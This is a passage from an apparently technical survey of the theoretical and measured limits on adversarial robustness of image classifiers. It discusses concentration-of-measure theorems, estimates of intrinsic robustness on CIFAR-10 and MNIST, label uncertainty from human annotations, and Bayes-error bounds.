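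The altered images in this proof are all possible outputs of the generator g. An attacker who can change pixels freely may fool a classifier with a smaller change, but the classifier can be modified so that the change needed is at least half as large as when the attacker is limited to generated images. For any input, the modified classifier finds the nearest image that g can produce and returns the original classifier's label for that image. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the generated image nearest to the result is at most r from it, and so within 2r of the starting image. The attacker therefore succeeds only if the original classifier changes its answer on some generated image within 2r of the starting image.

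The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it also applies to perfect classifiers and to people. If its premises hold and d is very large, tiny perturbations would change the label a person gives to most images. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

The same reasoning applies to concentration over all images at once. Suppose that every set with probability at least 1% came within ε of 99% of images. Cats make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so an attacker with budget ε could then turn most images of trucks into images of real cats. The distribution as a whole therefore can't be that concentrated at a budget too small to change true labels. Each class could still be concentrated separately, like Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres.

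For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 and estimated how smooth it was. Their bound implied that at least a quarter of the generated images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than a tenth of the average image length. Perturbations of about 0.2% of that length were enough to fool an adversarially trained network on the same share of images. The bound therefore explains little of that network's weakness, although they thought their smoothness estimate had made the bound too loose. A generator only approximates the real distribution. If its images would have to move by δ on average to match real ones, the upper bound on the average distance to a changed label is larger by δ for real images.

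### Classes spread through pixel space

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues needs neither a generator nor a classifier that makes mistakes. Pictures are points in the cube [0,1]ⁿ, and each class c has a probability density that never exceeds some number U_c. This number is 1 if the class is spread evenly through the cube and grows as the class becomes more tightly packed. The classifier must also assign label c to no more than half of the cube, which has to be true for all but at most one class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate the result for ℓ2 perturbations. A random picture from class c is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

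1 − U_c × exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

(Shafahi and colleagues print 2π instead of π in the exponent, but the isoperimetric inequality from which they start gives π.)

The proof starts from the part of the cube that doesn't have label c, which fills at least half of the volume. Expanding this part by ε leaves at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube uncovered. Every safe picture of class c lies in that remainder. Since the density is at most U_c, the probability of the remainder is at most U_c times its volume. The theorem also covers perfect classifiers because it uses the corrupted-instance definition.

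For an evenly spread class, the bound implies that at least 85% of pictures are misclassified or have an adversarial example at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and at least 99% at a budget of 1. But the bound is extremely sensitive to the density. If every pixel value in a class stays within 90% of the available range, the class fits into a box with a volume of 0.9^3,072, so U_c is more than 10^140. The formula then gives a negative number, which is uninformative, until ε reaches about 10, twenty times the usual budget. If images lie exactly on a surface of lower dimension, U_c is infinite and the formula never gives any information. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel to give such a surface some volume, but its density may still be enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy very small volumes.

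Shafahi and colleagues treated U_c as a rough measure of how simple a class of images is, and they compared two ten-class datasets of almost the same dimension. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 network was far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They took this as a sign that the limit on robustness is lower for photographs, which are more varied than digits. Dimension alone can't explain the difference, but the comparison measures the robustness the networks attained, so part of the gap may come from training that works less well on photographs.

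The theorem guarantees almost nothing for ℓ∞ perturbations. Its formula is the same as for ℓ2, and at 8/255 it is negative even for an evenly spread class. No proof could do much better in general, as a classifier that looks at a single pixel shows. It answers "dark" if that pixel is below 0.5 and "light" otherwise. Changing the other values has no effect, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 expands the "dark" half of the cube from 50% of the volume to only about 53%.

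### A condition on each class

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, found one condition that covers the sphere, the smooth generator and the evenly filled cube. It compares the distribution μ of one class with every other distribution ν:

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ × √(2 KL(ν‖μ))

W₂ is a transport distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn μ into ν. KL is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and σ is a constant that Dohmatob likens to the natural noise level of the class. The condition means that if the relative entropy between ν and μ is small, the transport distance between them must be small too.

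A bound on robustness follows in a few steps. Let err be the classifier's error rate on the class, and let acc be the probability of its safe inputs, which lie more than ε from every error. Keeping only the errors gives a new distribution whose relative entropy is log(1/err), so μ is at most σ√(2 log(1/err)) away from it. Keeping only the safe inputs gives another distribution, at most σ√(2 log(1/acc)) away. The two new distributions must be at least ε apart, because every error is more than ε from every safe input. The route from one to the other through μ can't be shorter than the direct one, so ε is at most the sum of these two distances. Rearranging gives

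acc ≤ exp(−(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²)) whenever ε ≥ ε*, where ε* = σ√(2 log(1/err))

For an error rate of 1%, the critical budget ε* is about 3.0σ. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises it only to 5.3σ, though the bound does not apply to a perfect classifier. The general result is weaker than the exact one for the Gaussian. At a budget of 4.65 and σ = 1, it caps robust accuracy at 27%, but the true limit is 1%.

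Real classes could break this premise in two ways. First, a class may consist of separate clusters, such as horses seen from the side and close-ups of their heads. If no images lie between the clusters, the condition fails, and a classifier could make all its mistakes in one cluster, out of reach of images in the other. Second, σ can't be smaller than the standard deviation of the class in any direction. If brightness varies as in the earlier example, σ is at least 5.5, so for an error rate of 1% the bound is vacuous for budgets below about 17.

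Dohmatob also states a version for ℓ∞ in which the critical budget is smaller by a factor of √n. This version can't be correct in general. One counterexample uses standard Gaussian data in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier that errs only when the first value is below −2.33, which happens 1% of the time. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11, the ℓ∞ version would limit the classifier's robust accuracy to about 1%. But the attacker can lower the first value by only 0.11, and changes to the other values don't help, so the robust accuracy is 98.7%. Prescott and colleagues proved that an error region of this kind is the best possible for standard Gaussian data in ℓ∞, and that the limit on robust accuracy is the same in any number of dimensions.

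Dohmatob tested the ℓ∞ predictions on an MNIST network with 98% accuracy. As the allowed perturbation grew, the network's accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed, and Dohmatob suggested that MNIST might be concentrated too. One network can't establish this, because its collapse shows only how robust that network is. If MNIST were concentrated, every classifier with the same error rate would collapse as well.

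## Measuring concentration in real image datasets

The low limits in these theorems apply to photographs only if photographs are concentrated too, and testing this requires measuring the concentration function h on real images. This is difficult because we have only a finite sample from the unknown distribution μ of natural images, and there are far too many sets E to search for the one that expands least. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues published a method that replaces μ with the sample and searches only sets with a simple shape.

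### Replacing the distribution with a sample

The empirical probability of a set is the share of the sampled pictures that fall inside it. To estimate concentration, one can look for a set that contains at least a share α of the sample and whose ε-expansion contains as little of the rest as possible. The search must be restricted to certain kinds of sets, because otherwise it can overfit the sample. Suppose α is 5% and all the sampled pictures lie more than ε apart. Then E can consist of any 5% of them. Its ε-expansion contains no other sampled picture, so the estimate of h is 5%, the lowest possible value, however concentrated the true distribution is. But a new picture would almost never fall inside E, so the true probability of E is close to zero.

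The remedy is to search a collection G of sets that are too simple to fit a sample this closely. Mahloujifar and colleagues express simplicity through a complexity penalty φ(m, δ). This is an upper bound on the chance that, in a sample of m pictures, some set in G has an empirical probability that differs from its true probability by δ or more. A second penalty, φ_ε, does the same for the expansions of the sets in G. Let h_G be the smallest expansion within the collection and ĥ_G the value found on the sample. With probability at least 1 − 2(φ + φ_ε),

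h_G(α − δ) − δ ≤ ĥ_G(α) ≤ h_G(α + δ) + δ

The left-hand inequality holds because the set that is best on the sample has a true probability of at least α − δ, and the true probability of its expansion is within δ of the empirical one. The sample estimate of h_G therefore can't be much smaller than the true value. Similar reasoning gives the right-hand inequality.

This guarantee concerns h_G, which may be well above h because G leaves out most sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore let the collection grow with the sample. If T is the number of simple pieces that make up each set, the estimate converges to h with probability 1 under four conditions (and if h has no jump at α):

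- The penalty for the sets shrinks fast enough as T grows.
- The penalty for their expansions does too.
- The tolerance δ goes to zero.
- The collection becomes rich enough for h_G to approach h.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, they chose sets containing everything outside T boxes, where a box (a hyperrectangle) gives each pixel value a permitted range. For ℓ2, they chose unions of T balls. These shapes suit their norms because the expanded sets are about as simple as the originals. Expanding a ball in ℓ2 gives a larger ball, and expanding the outside of a box in ℓ∞ gives the outside of a smaller box. In both cases, T⁴ samples are enough to satisfy the conditions.

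Neural networks could define much more flexible regions. Large enough networks can approximate any region, so they would meet the fourth condition. Nobody knows whether they meet the second, because there are bounds on the complexity of the regions that a network of a given size can define, but no known bound on the complexity of their expansions. A search among such regions might find one whose expansion avoids nearly all the sampled pictures but covers a large share of new ones. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried regions defined by neural networks, they found a large gap between the results on training and test pictures.

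### Boxes and balls

Finding the best T boxes is still too hard to do exactly, so Mahloujifar and colleagues used a heuristic. They assumed that pictures form dense clusters. An error inside a cluster would be close to many pictures, so the errors should lie outside the clusters. The search for ℓ∞ has five steps:

1. For each training picture, measure the distance to its 50th-nearest neighbour. A short distance indicates a dense neighbourhood.
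2. Take the densest share q of the pictures and sort them into T clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups points around T centres.
3. Draw a box around each cluster, as small as possible.
4. Extend each box by ε on every side, and let the error region be everything outside the extended boxes.
5. Increase q as far as possible while at least a share α of the training pictures remains in the error region.

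If a pixel's value ranges from 0.20 to 0.60 within a cluster, for example, extending the box by 8/255 makes it run from 0.17 to 0.63. An attacker can't move a picture from inside the original box to outside the extended one, so every picture in an original box is safe. The adversarial risk is at most the share of pictures outside the original boxes.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with α = 5%, the best settings were 40 boxes and q = 73%. The error region contained 5.94% of the test images, and its expansion contained 18.13%. A classifier that misclassified only the images in the error region would therefore have a robust accuracy of about 82%.

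To compare this with trained networks, Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search with α set close to each network's error rate. The first two networks in the table are from Mądry and colleagues, and the third, designed for MNIST, is from Schott and colleagues. Each cell gives the error rate followed by the adversarial risk.

| Dataset and budget | Trained network | Region found by search |
|---|---|---|
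| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.70% → 52.96% | 14.22% → 29.21% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.20% → 10.70% | 1.35% → 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.00% → 20.00% | 1.08% → 2.12% |

The networks' risks were measured using attacks, so the true values may be higher. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration couldn't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, but that the MNIST network was already close to its limit for ℓ∞ perturbations. Later work supported the first conclusion and overturned the second.

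In the ℓ2 search, the errors lie inside balls centred on training pictures. The algorithm adds one ball at a time, choosing the one whose expansion adds the fewest pictures. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.49, close to the usual 0.5, a region of 5.14% grew only to 5.83%. A half-space, the shape Gilmer and colleagues used on MNIST, did almost as well, growing from 5.27% to 5.93%. The balls did clearly better on MNIST, where a region of about 1% grew to 4.15% at a budget of 3.16, compared with 9.73% for the half-space.

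The convergence theorem doesn't show how close these estimates are to h, because it only describes the limit as the sample size goes to infinity. With 40 boxes, T⁴ is 2.56 million, far more than the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. The box search also overfitted. At 8/255, the expansion had a probability of 13.69% on the training pictures and 18.13% on the test pictures. At 16/255, with 75 boxes, the probabilities were 19.77% and 28.83%.

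### Half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues tested the box search on data for which they could calculate h exactly. They drew 30,000 points from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, and set the ℓ∞ budget to one standard deviation. For α = 5%, the true value of h is 25.95%, but the box search returned 89.75%. For α = 50%, the true value is 84.13%, but every region the box search found expanded to cover all the data. Their own search, which considers only half-spaces, gave 26.37% and 84.18%.

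A half-space contains the pictures for which a weighted sum of the pixel values falls below a threshold. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can lower this sum by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Expanding the half-space raises its threshold by that amount, and the searcher can count exactly how many pictures this adds. Other norms work the same way but measure the weights differently. The expansion adds few pictures if ‖w‖₁ is small and the weighted sum varies widely between pictures.

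These two aims can conflict. Suppose, as before, that the average brightness of pictures has a standard deviation of 0.1, that a single pixel value has one of 0.25, and that both follow bell curves. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can darken every pixel, lowering average brightness by 0.031, or 0.31 standard deviations. A region containing the darkest 5% of pictures then expands to 9.2%. The attacker can also lower a single pixel value by 0.031, but that is only 0.13 standard deviations, so a region containing the 5% of pictures in which that pixel is darkest expands to just 6.4%. In ℓ2, the single-pixel region expands more, because darkening a whole picture uses far more of the budget than darkening one pixel.

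Prescott and colleagues' algorithm searches between these extremes. It starts from the principal components of the training pictures, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. It raises each component's weights to increasingly high powers, keeping their signs, so that more of the total weight falls on a few pixels. It sets each threshold so that a share α of the training pictures falls below it, and keeps the half-space that expands least. Prescott and colleagues used half of each dataset for the search and half for testing, and repeated this with five different splits. The table gives test results for both searches in ℓ∞. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

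| Dataset | Budget | Boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the intrinsic robustness of classifiers with an error rate of at least 5% is therefore at least about 93.7%. It can't exceed 95%, because a classifier that mislabels 5% of unaltered images also fails on those images under attack. The limit is thus known to within about 1.3 percentage points and is far above the 75.28% that the most robust trained network reaches.

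On MNIST, the half-space has an adversarial risk of only 1.75%, compared with 10.70% for Mądry and colleagues' network, and its error rate is only slightly higher than the network's 1.20%. Concentration therefore leaves plenty of room for improvement on MNIST as well. The network had looked nearly optimal when its risk was compared with the 8.28% from the box search.

### Why the true limit may be higher

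Since h is the smallest expansion that any set of sufficient probability can have, every region a search finds gives an upper bound on h and therefore a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. A better search may raise the estimate of intrinsic robustness, but apart from sampling error, it can't show that the true limit is below a bound already found. The box search's figure of about 82% for CIFAR-10 was a valid lower bound on the limit but a poor estimate of it.

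Prescott and colleagues divide the error in such estimates into three parts:

- Modelling error arises because the best set in the collection may expand more than the best set of all. It can only make the estimate of h too high.
- Optimisation error arises because the search may miss the best set in the collection. It, too, can only make the estimate too high.
- Sampling error arises because a finite sample differs from the true distribution. It can go either way.

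Sampling error tends to make a region look better on the training pictures than it is, because the search chose the region for its performance on those pictures. Testing on fresh pictures removes this bias, but Mahloujifar and colleagues used the test pictures to choose the number of boxes, so a little of it remains in their figures. With 30,000 test pictures, chance would typically shift a figure like 6.28% by only about 0.14 percentage points.

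A richer collection reduces the modelling error but makes the other two errors harder to control. For the same sampling error, the theory requires more than T times as many pictures for T boxes as for one half-space. The search is also harder because it must place every box. This explains how the simpler shape could give much better results, even though enough boxes could in principle approximate any half-space.

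A search can also never prove that images are concentrated. Even if every region it found expanded to 90% of the data, a region it missed might expand to less, as one did for the Gaussian points.

### Bounds from generated images

Proving that the limit is low requires a bound in the opposite direction. Fawzi and colleagues had proved one for images from a smooth generator, but their argument works only if images of different classes have latent vectors close together. Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to conditional generative models, which in effect use a separate generator for each class to turn standard Gaussian latent vectors into images, so the classes can be far apart.

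As in Fawzi and colleagues' proof, the Gaussian theorem applies to the latent vectors, and the smoothness of the generator carries the result over to images. The new argument starts from the latent vectors whose images the classifier mislabels. Suppose it mislabels a share αᵢ of the images in class i, and generator i moves an image at most Lᵢ times as far as its latent vector moves. When pᵢ is the share of images in class i, this gives

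adversarial risk ≥ Σ pᵢ Φ(Φ⁻¹(αᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ

Here δ allows for a small share of latent vectors around which the generator is less smooth.

Zhang and colleagues applied the bound to two generators: an ACGAN they trained to produce handwritten digits from 100 random numbers, and BigGAN, which produces photographs from 120 random numbers. For BigGAN, they chose ten ImageNet classes similar to those of CIFAR-10 and shrank the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. They also trained classifiers on the generated images, so that the bound and the measured robustness applied to the same distribution. The table compares the best robust accuracy under a PGD attack with the upper bound, for α = 1.5% on the digits and 15% on the photographs.

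| ℓ2 budget | Digits: best classifier | Digits: bound | Photographs: best classifier | Photographs: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 80.0% |

At a budget of 2, the best classifier on the photographs falls more than 30 percentage points short of the bound. Since the true limit could be anywhere below this upper bound, the gap alone doesn't prove that better classifiers exist.

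The bound may also be too low, because it depends on an estimate of L. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 latent vectors, tried 2,000 random neighbours of each, and recorded the largest ratio of the change in the image to the change in the latent vector. In 120 dimensions, random neighbours will usually miss the steepest direction, so the method underestimates L. If the true L were twice the estimate, the bound for photographs at a budget of 2 would rise from 81.8% to about 83.5%. It cannot exceed 85%, because α is 15%.

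The figures also match the version of the theorem that assumes an error rate of at least α in every class. If the classifier could distribute its errors freely, it could mislabel all of one class and half of another, which together make up 15% of the images. The same formula then gives a bound of about 84.5%, and this bound hardly restricts robustness for the wider family F_α.

An experiment by Fawzi and colleagues on SVHN shows how much the smoothness step loosens such bounds. They compared the bound with the smallest perturbation size that fools a network on a quarter of the images. In latent space, where the generator's smoothness doesn't affect the bound, the bound was about two and a half times that size. In pixel space, with the attack restricted to generated images, it was nearly twelve times that size, at 36% of an image's norm compared with 3.1%.

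Zhang and colleagues also looked for a lower bound on the limit. They had proved that staying on the data manifold doesn't change the limit for F_α, so the robustness of any classifier in that family against on-manifold attacks is a lower bound. They attacked the classifiers by searching for latent vectors whose images were close to the original but misclassified. Robust accuracy was much higher than under the ordinary attack, and on the photographs it came close to the upper bound. This suggests that the limit is well above what the classifiers attained under the ordinary attack. However, the search depends heavily on its starting point and settings, and every adversarial example it misses inflates the estimated lower bound. The half-space results don't have this weakness, because they don't require an attack.

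### Small pictures, generated pictures and unlikely errors

All these measurements use pictures of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues object that nobody tested how concentration changes when the resolution of the same pictures increases. This matters because several of the theorems predict that robustness gets worse with dimension.

The single-pixel example largely answers the objection for ℓ∞ and F_α. The region expands from 5% to 6.4% whether the picture has a thousand other pixels or a million, so intrinsic robustness stays at or above 93.6% unless individual pixels vary much less in large photographs, and there is no obvious reason why they should. In ℓ2, a fixed budget changes the average brightness of a large picture even less than that of a small one, so a region of dark pictures expands more slowly. Resolution could still matter a great deal for narrower families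 of classifiers, which can't confine their errors to images selected by one pixel or by overall brightness.

Only the generative bounds depend on generated pictures, since the region searches use real ones. Prescott and colleagues note that the generated distribution may differ from the real one. BigGAN's images vary in at most 120 independent ways, while real photographs may vary in many more. A generator may also leave out unusual pictures, on which a classifier could make mistakes that are too far from most other pictures for an attack to reach. The correction for imperfect generators by Fawzi and colleagues doesn't help, because it applies to the average distance to a changed label, not to robust accuracy at a fixed budget. It also requires knowing how far the generated distribution is from the real one.

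Zhang and Evans raise a more serious objection, that sensible training might never produce such error regions. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged this problem with their own MNIST half-space in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), an earlier version of their paper on concentric spheres. Prescott and colleagues turn a half-space into a classifier by taking the true labels and making them wrong everywhere inside it. The resulting classifier mislabels every image inside the half-space, even a clear photograph of a truck, and correctly labels every image outside it, even those so blurred that people disagree about them.

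The half-space results therefore rule out the explanation that adversarial examples exist on these datasets because images are so concentrated that any classifier with an error rate of a few per cent must be vulnerable. They don't show that training could reach 93.7% robust accuracy, because that depends on which mistakes a trained classifier is likely to make. To account for this, Zhang and Evans consider only classifiers whose errors fall on images with more ambiguous labels.

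## Limits that account for ambiguous labels

Zhang and Evans motivate this restriction with an example of two Gaussian clouds, for which they found the least expansive region exactly. Half the inputs come from a cloud around −θ and half from one around θ, and each input's true label is that of the nearer centre. Under ℓ2 distance, the least expansive region is a half-space at the far end of one cloud.

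The proof applies the Gaussian theorem to each cloud separately. Take the standard deviation as the unit of distance. If a region of probability α covers a share u of one cloud, it covers 2α − u of the other, and its expansion has a probability of at least

½Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + ε) + ½Φ(Φ⁻¹(2α − u) + ε)

This sum falls as the two shares become more unequal. The least expansive region therefore lies as much as possible in a single cloud, which puts it at that cloud's far end.

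Suppose the centres are four standard deviations apart, the budget is half a standard deviation and α is 1%. The best error region starts about two standard deviations beyond one centre and expands to 3.0%, so the limit on robust accuracy is 97.0%. A trained classifier is more likely to place its boundary slightly to one side of the midpoint and err between the clouds. A shift of 0.18 standard deviations also gives an error rate of 1%, but the error region then expands to 7.5%, leaving a robust accuracy of 92.5%.

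Nobody knows how to describe the set of classifiers that learning methods could produce, so Zhang and Evans approximate it using disagreement between human labels.

### Label uncertainty

Their measure of disagreement uses CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many different people gave to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Let η_y(x) be the share of people who give image x the label y, and let c(x) be its official label in CIFAR-10. The label uncertainty of the image is

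1 − η_c(x)(x) + max over y ≠ c(x) of η_y(x)

If everyone calls a picture of a truck a truck, its score is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If 50% of people call a picture of a cat a cat, 40% a dog and 10% a frog, its score is 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A score of 1 means that another label is as popular as the official one, and a score of 2 means that everyone agrees on a different label, so the official one is probably a mistake. The label uncertainty of a region, LU(E), is the average score of the images in it.

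More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. Zhang and Evans trained networks of several designs, with and without adversarial training, and at regular points during training they scored the unaltered images that each network misclassified. As the networks became more accurate, the average score of the images they still misclassified rose. For the leading robust networks on RobustBench, that average was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

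Ambiguous images are therefore overrepresented among the errors, but they don't make up most of them. The misclassified images have an average score of 0.23, so at most 46% of them can score 0.5 or more.

### The constrained limit

Zhang and Evans add a condition on label uncertainty to the usual search for the least expansive region:

minimise μ(E_ε) subject to μ(E) ≥ α and LU(E) ≥ γ

The intrinsic robustness of F_α,γ is one minus this minimum, where F_α,γ is the family of classifiers that have an error rate of at least α and whose errors have an average label uncertainty of at least γ. Raising γ can lower this limit but cannot increase it, and setting γ to 0 removes the condition on label uncertainty. Zhang and Evans set γ to 0.17, the bottom of the range for robust networks. They used half of the test images to search for regions made of balls or boxes, and the other half to evaluate those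 regions. The table gives their average estimates of the limit for α = 5%.

| Norm and budget | Ignoring labels (γ = 0) | Using labels (γ = 0.17) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accounting for ambiguous labels lowers the estimate by only 1.4 percentage points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. The drop is much larger for an error rate of 8%, about that of the best robust network at the time, where the estimate falls from about 90% to about 82%. That network reached 66%. One possible reason for the larger drop is that a larger error region needs more ambiguous images to keep its average score at 0.17, and such images are scarce.

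Zhang and Evans attribute adversarial vulnerability to errors on unaltered images, concentration and ambiguous inputs. By their estimates for 8/255, errors on unaltered images take 8 points off a perfect score, concentration about 2 and ambiguous inputs about 8. They conclude that ambiguous inputs may be a more fundamental cause than concentration. But the network's 66% is another 16 points below the constrained limit, and none of the three causes explains that gap. The most robust network now reaches 75.28%, with an error rate of 6.4%. The estimates for error rates of 5% and 8% suggest a limit between 82% and 91% for such a network, so some of the gap remains.

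The fall from 90% to 82% may also come partly from the search, since a better region could raise the estimate. The search requires every ball or box to have an average score of at least γ, although only the region as a whole has to meet this condition. A region could qualify if a quarter of its images scored 0.7 and the rest, the clear images, scored 0. The clear images could then lie in an out-of-the-way half-space like those that Prescott and colleagues found, but the search excludes such a combination.

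Zhang and Evans treat their estimate as more accurate because it is closer to the robustness of trained networks. This is weak evidence, because the original box search also came closer to trained networks than the half-space search did, and it was the worse estimate. F_α,γ also allows classifiers to mix clear and ambiguous errors, so it still contains some that no sensible training would produce. Its true limit could therefore be well above 82%, while the limit for classifiers that people can actually train is well below it.

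The human labels cover few images, which adds statistical uncertainty. Zhang and Evans proved that, with high probability, the measured label uncertainty of a region is within (4δ + δ_η)/(α − δ) of its true value, where δ is the sampling error in the region's probability and δ_η is the average error in the human label shares. With 5,000 images, δ is typically about 0.3 percentage points for a region with 5% probability. Even with perfect human labels, the theorem would then allow an error of about 0.26, which is larger than γ. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

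### Whether γ describes the images or the networks

Since Zhang and Evans took γ from the errors of existing networks, the limit depends on current training methods as much as on the images. If a new method produced a classifier whose errors had an average score of 0.10, that classifier would be outside F_α,γ and the limit wouldn't apply to it. The choice of α has a similar weakness, but anyone can recalculate the limit for a lower error rate, whereas nobody knows what γ future classifiers will have.

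The best argument for the choice is that the label uncertainty of errors rose as networks improved, with both ordinary and adversarial training. This makes sense if better classifiers mainly correct their mistakes on clear images. If the trend continues, the label uncertainty of future classifiers' errors will stay above γ = 0.17, and the limit will apply to those classifiers until their error rates fall below α. But the trend comes from networks trained in similar ways, and the images don't force every accurate classifier to follow it. The 82% figure is therefore better understood as a forecast for classifiers that make the same kinds of mistakes as current ones than as a fixed property of CIFAR-10.

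### Refusing ambiguous images

Zhang and Evans also tested how much a classifier would gain by refusing the most ambiguous images. They removed the 2% of test images with label uncertainty above 0.7 and tested an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues on the rest. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Refusing 2% of the images could have raised robust accuracy to at most 60.7%, and only if the network had failed on every refused image under attack.

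These figures imply that the network failed under attack on about 170 of the 200 refused images, whereas it would have failed on about 80 of 200 images chosen at random. Very ambiguous images are much harder to classify robustly. But the network failed on a total of about 4,050 test images, so the refused images account for only about 4% of its failures.

The scores in this experiment depend on human labels and the official answer. A classifier in use would have neither, so the experiment isn't a working defence. Zhang and Evans tried to find ambiguous images automatically with confident learning, which uses a trained network's predicted probabilities to find likely labelling mistakes. The images it picked out didn't match the ones that people found ambiguous or mislabelled.

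### A bound from label noise

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to bound robust accuracy for all classifiers, without requiring a minimum error rate. They allow the same image to belong to different classes. If a blurred photograph has an 80% chance of showing a cat and a 20% chance of showing a dog, the best answer is "cat", but it is wrong 20% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all images is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach.

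To include an attacker, Zhang and Sun proceed in three steps:

1. Spread the label of each image evenly over all points within ε of it, since a robust classifier must give all of them that label. This blurs the distribution of each class.
2. Give each point the label that is most probable after blurring.
3. Count every point within ε of a boundary between these labels as a failure. Elsewhere, count the probability that the most probable label is wrong.

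Zhang and Sun proved that blurring can never lower the Bayes error. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, it raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. For CIFAR-10, their method gave an upper bound of 67.49% on robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Certified training had reached 62.84% by 2023, and they suggested that the bound helps to explain why progress had been slow.

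However, a classifier had already exceeded the bound five years before the bound was published. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used randomised smoothing to certify 68.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. The certificates cover every ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.435, which includes every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 2/255. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The margin over the bound is only 0.7 percentage points, and chance variation in a test set of this size is about half a point, so this result alone doesn't settle whether the bound can be exceeded.

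Networks tested with attacks exceed the bound by much more. The network that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255 must score at least as well at 2/255, unless AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples. For the bound to hold, AutoAttack must have missed them on nearly 8% of the test images.

The best deterministic certificates for standard networks are still below 67.49%. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports a record certified accuracy of 64.43% at 2/255 for certified training of networks with ReLU units, the most common kind. The same networks score 70.62% under AutoAttack. De Palma trained them to imitate an adversarially trained network that scores 73.26% under AutoAttack but has a certified accuracy of 1.2% on the first 500 test images. The slow progress of certified training may therefore be due more to the difficulty of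 verifying networks than to ambiguous images.

The formula can also give an upper bound that is too low, because it in effect applies the attacker's budget twice. Suppose "dark" inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4.7 and "light" ones between 5.3 and 10, with a budget of 0.3. A classifier with its boundary at 5 has a robust accuracy of 100%, because no input can cross the boundary. But blurring moves some of the probability into the gap, and the formula counts everything between 4.7 and 5.3 as a failure, which gives an upper bound of 98.4%.

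Another problem with the CIFAR-10 figure is that Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution of each class. They used kernel density estimation, which puts a small smooth bump of probability around each known image and adds up the bumps. In 3,072 dimensions, a few thousand images per class leave nearly all of the space empty, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, at between 3.1% and 5.2%, but the bound for CIFAR-10 assumes that at least 32.5% of images are lost. Most of that loss comes from how close the classes appear to lie after blurring, rather than from ambiguity in the original labels.

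## Limits set by how close the classes lie

Researchers can also use the images directly to measure how close the classes are, without estimating a density. The ball of radius ε around an image contains every version of it that the attacker may produce. If the balls around a photograph of a cat and one of a dog overlap, the attacker can turn both photographs into the same picture. Any label for that picture is wrong for one of the originals, so no classifier can be robustly right on both, and the two images conflict. In pixel space, two balls overlap exactly when their centres are at most 2ε apart, because the midpoint then lies in both. The resulting limit uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it needs no minimum error rate α.

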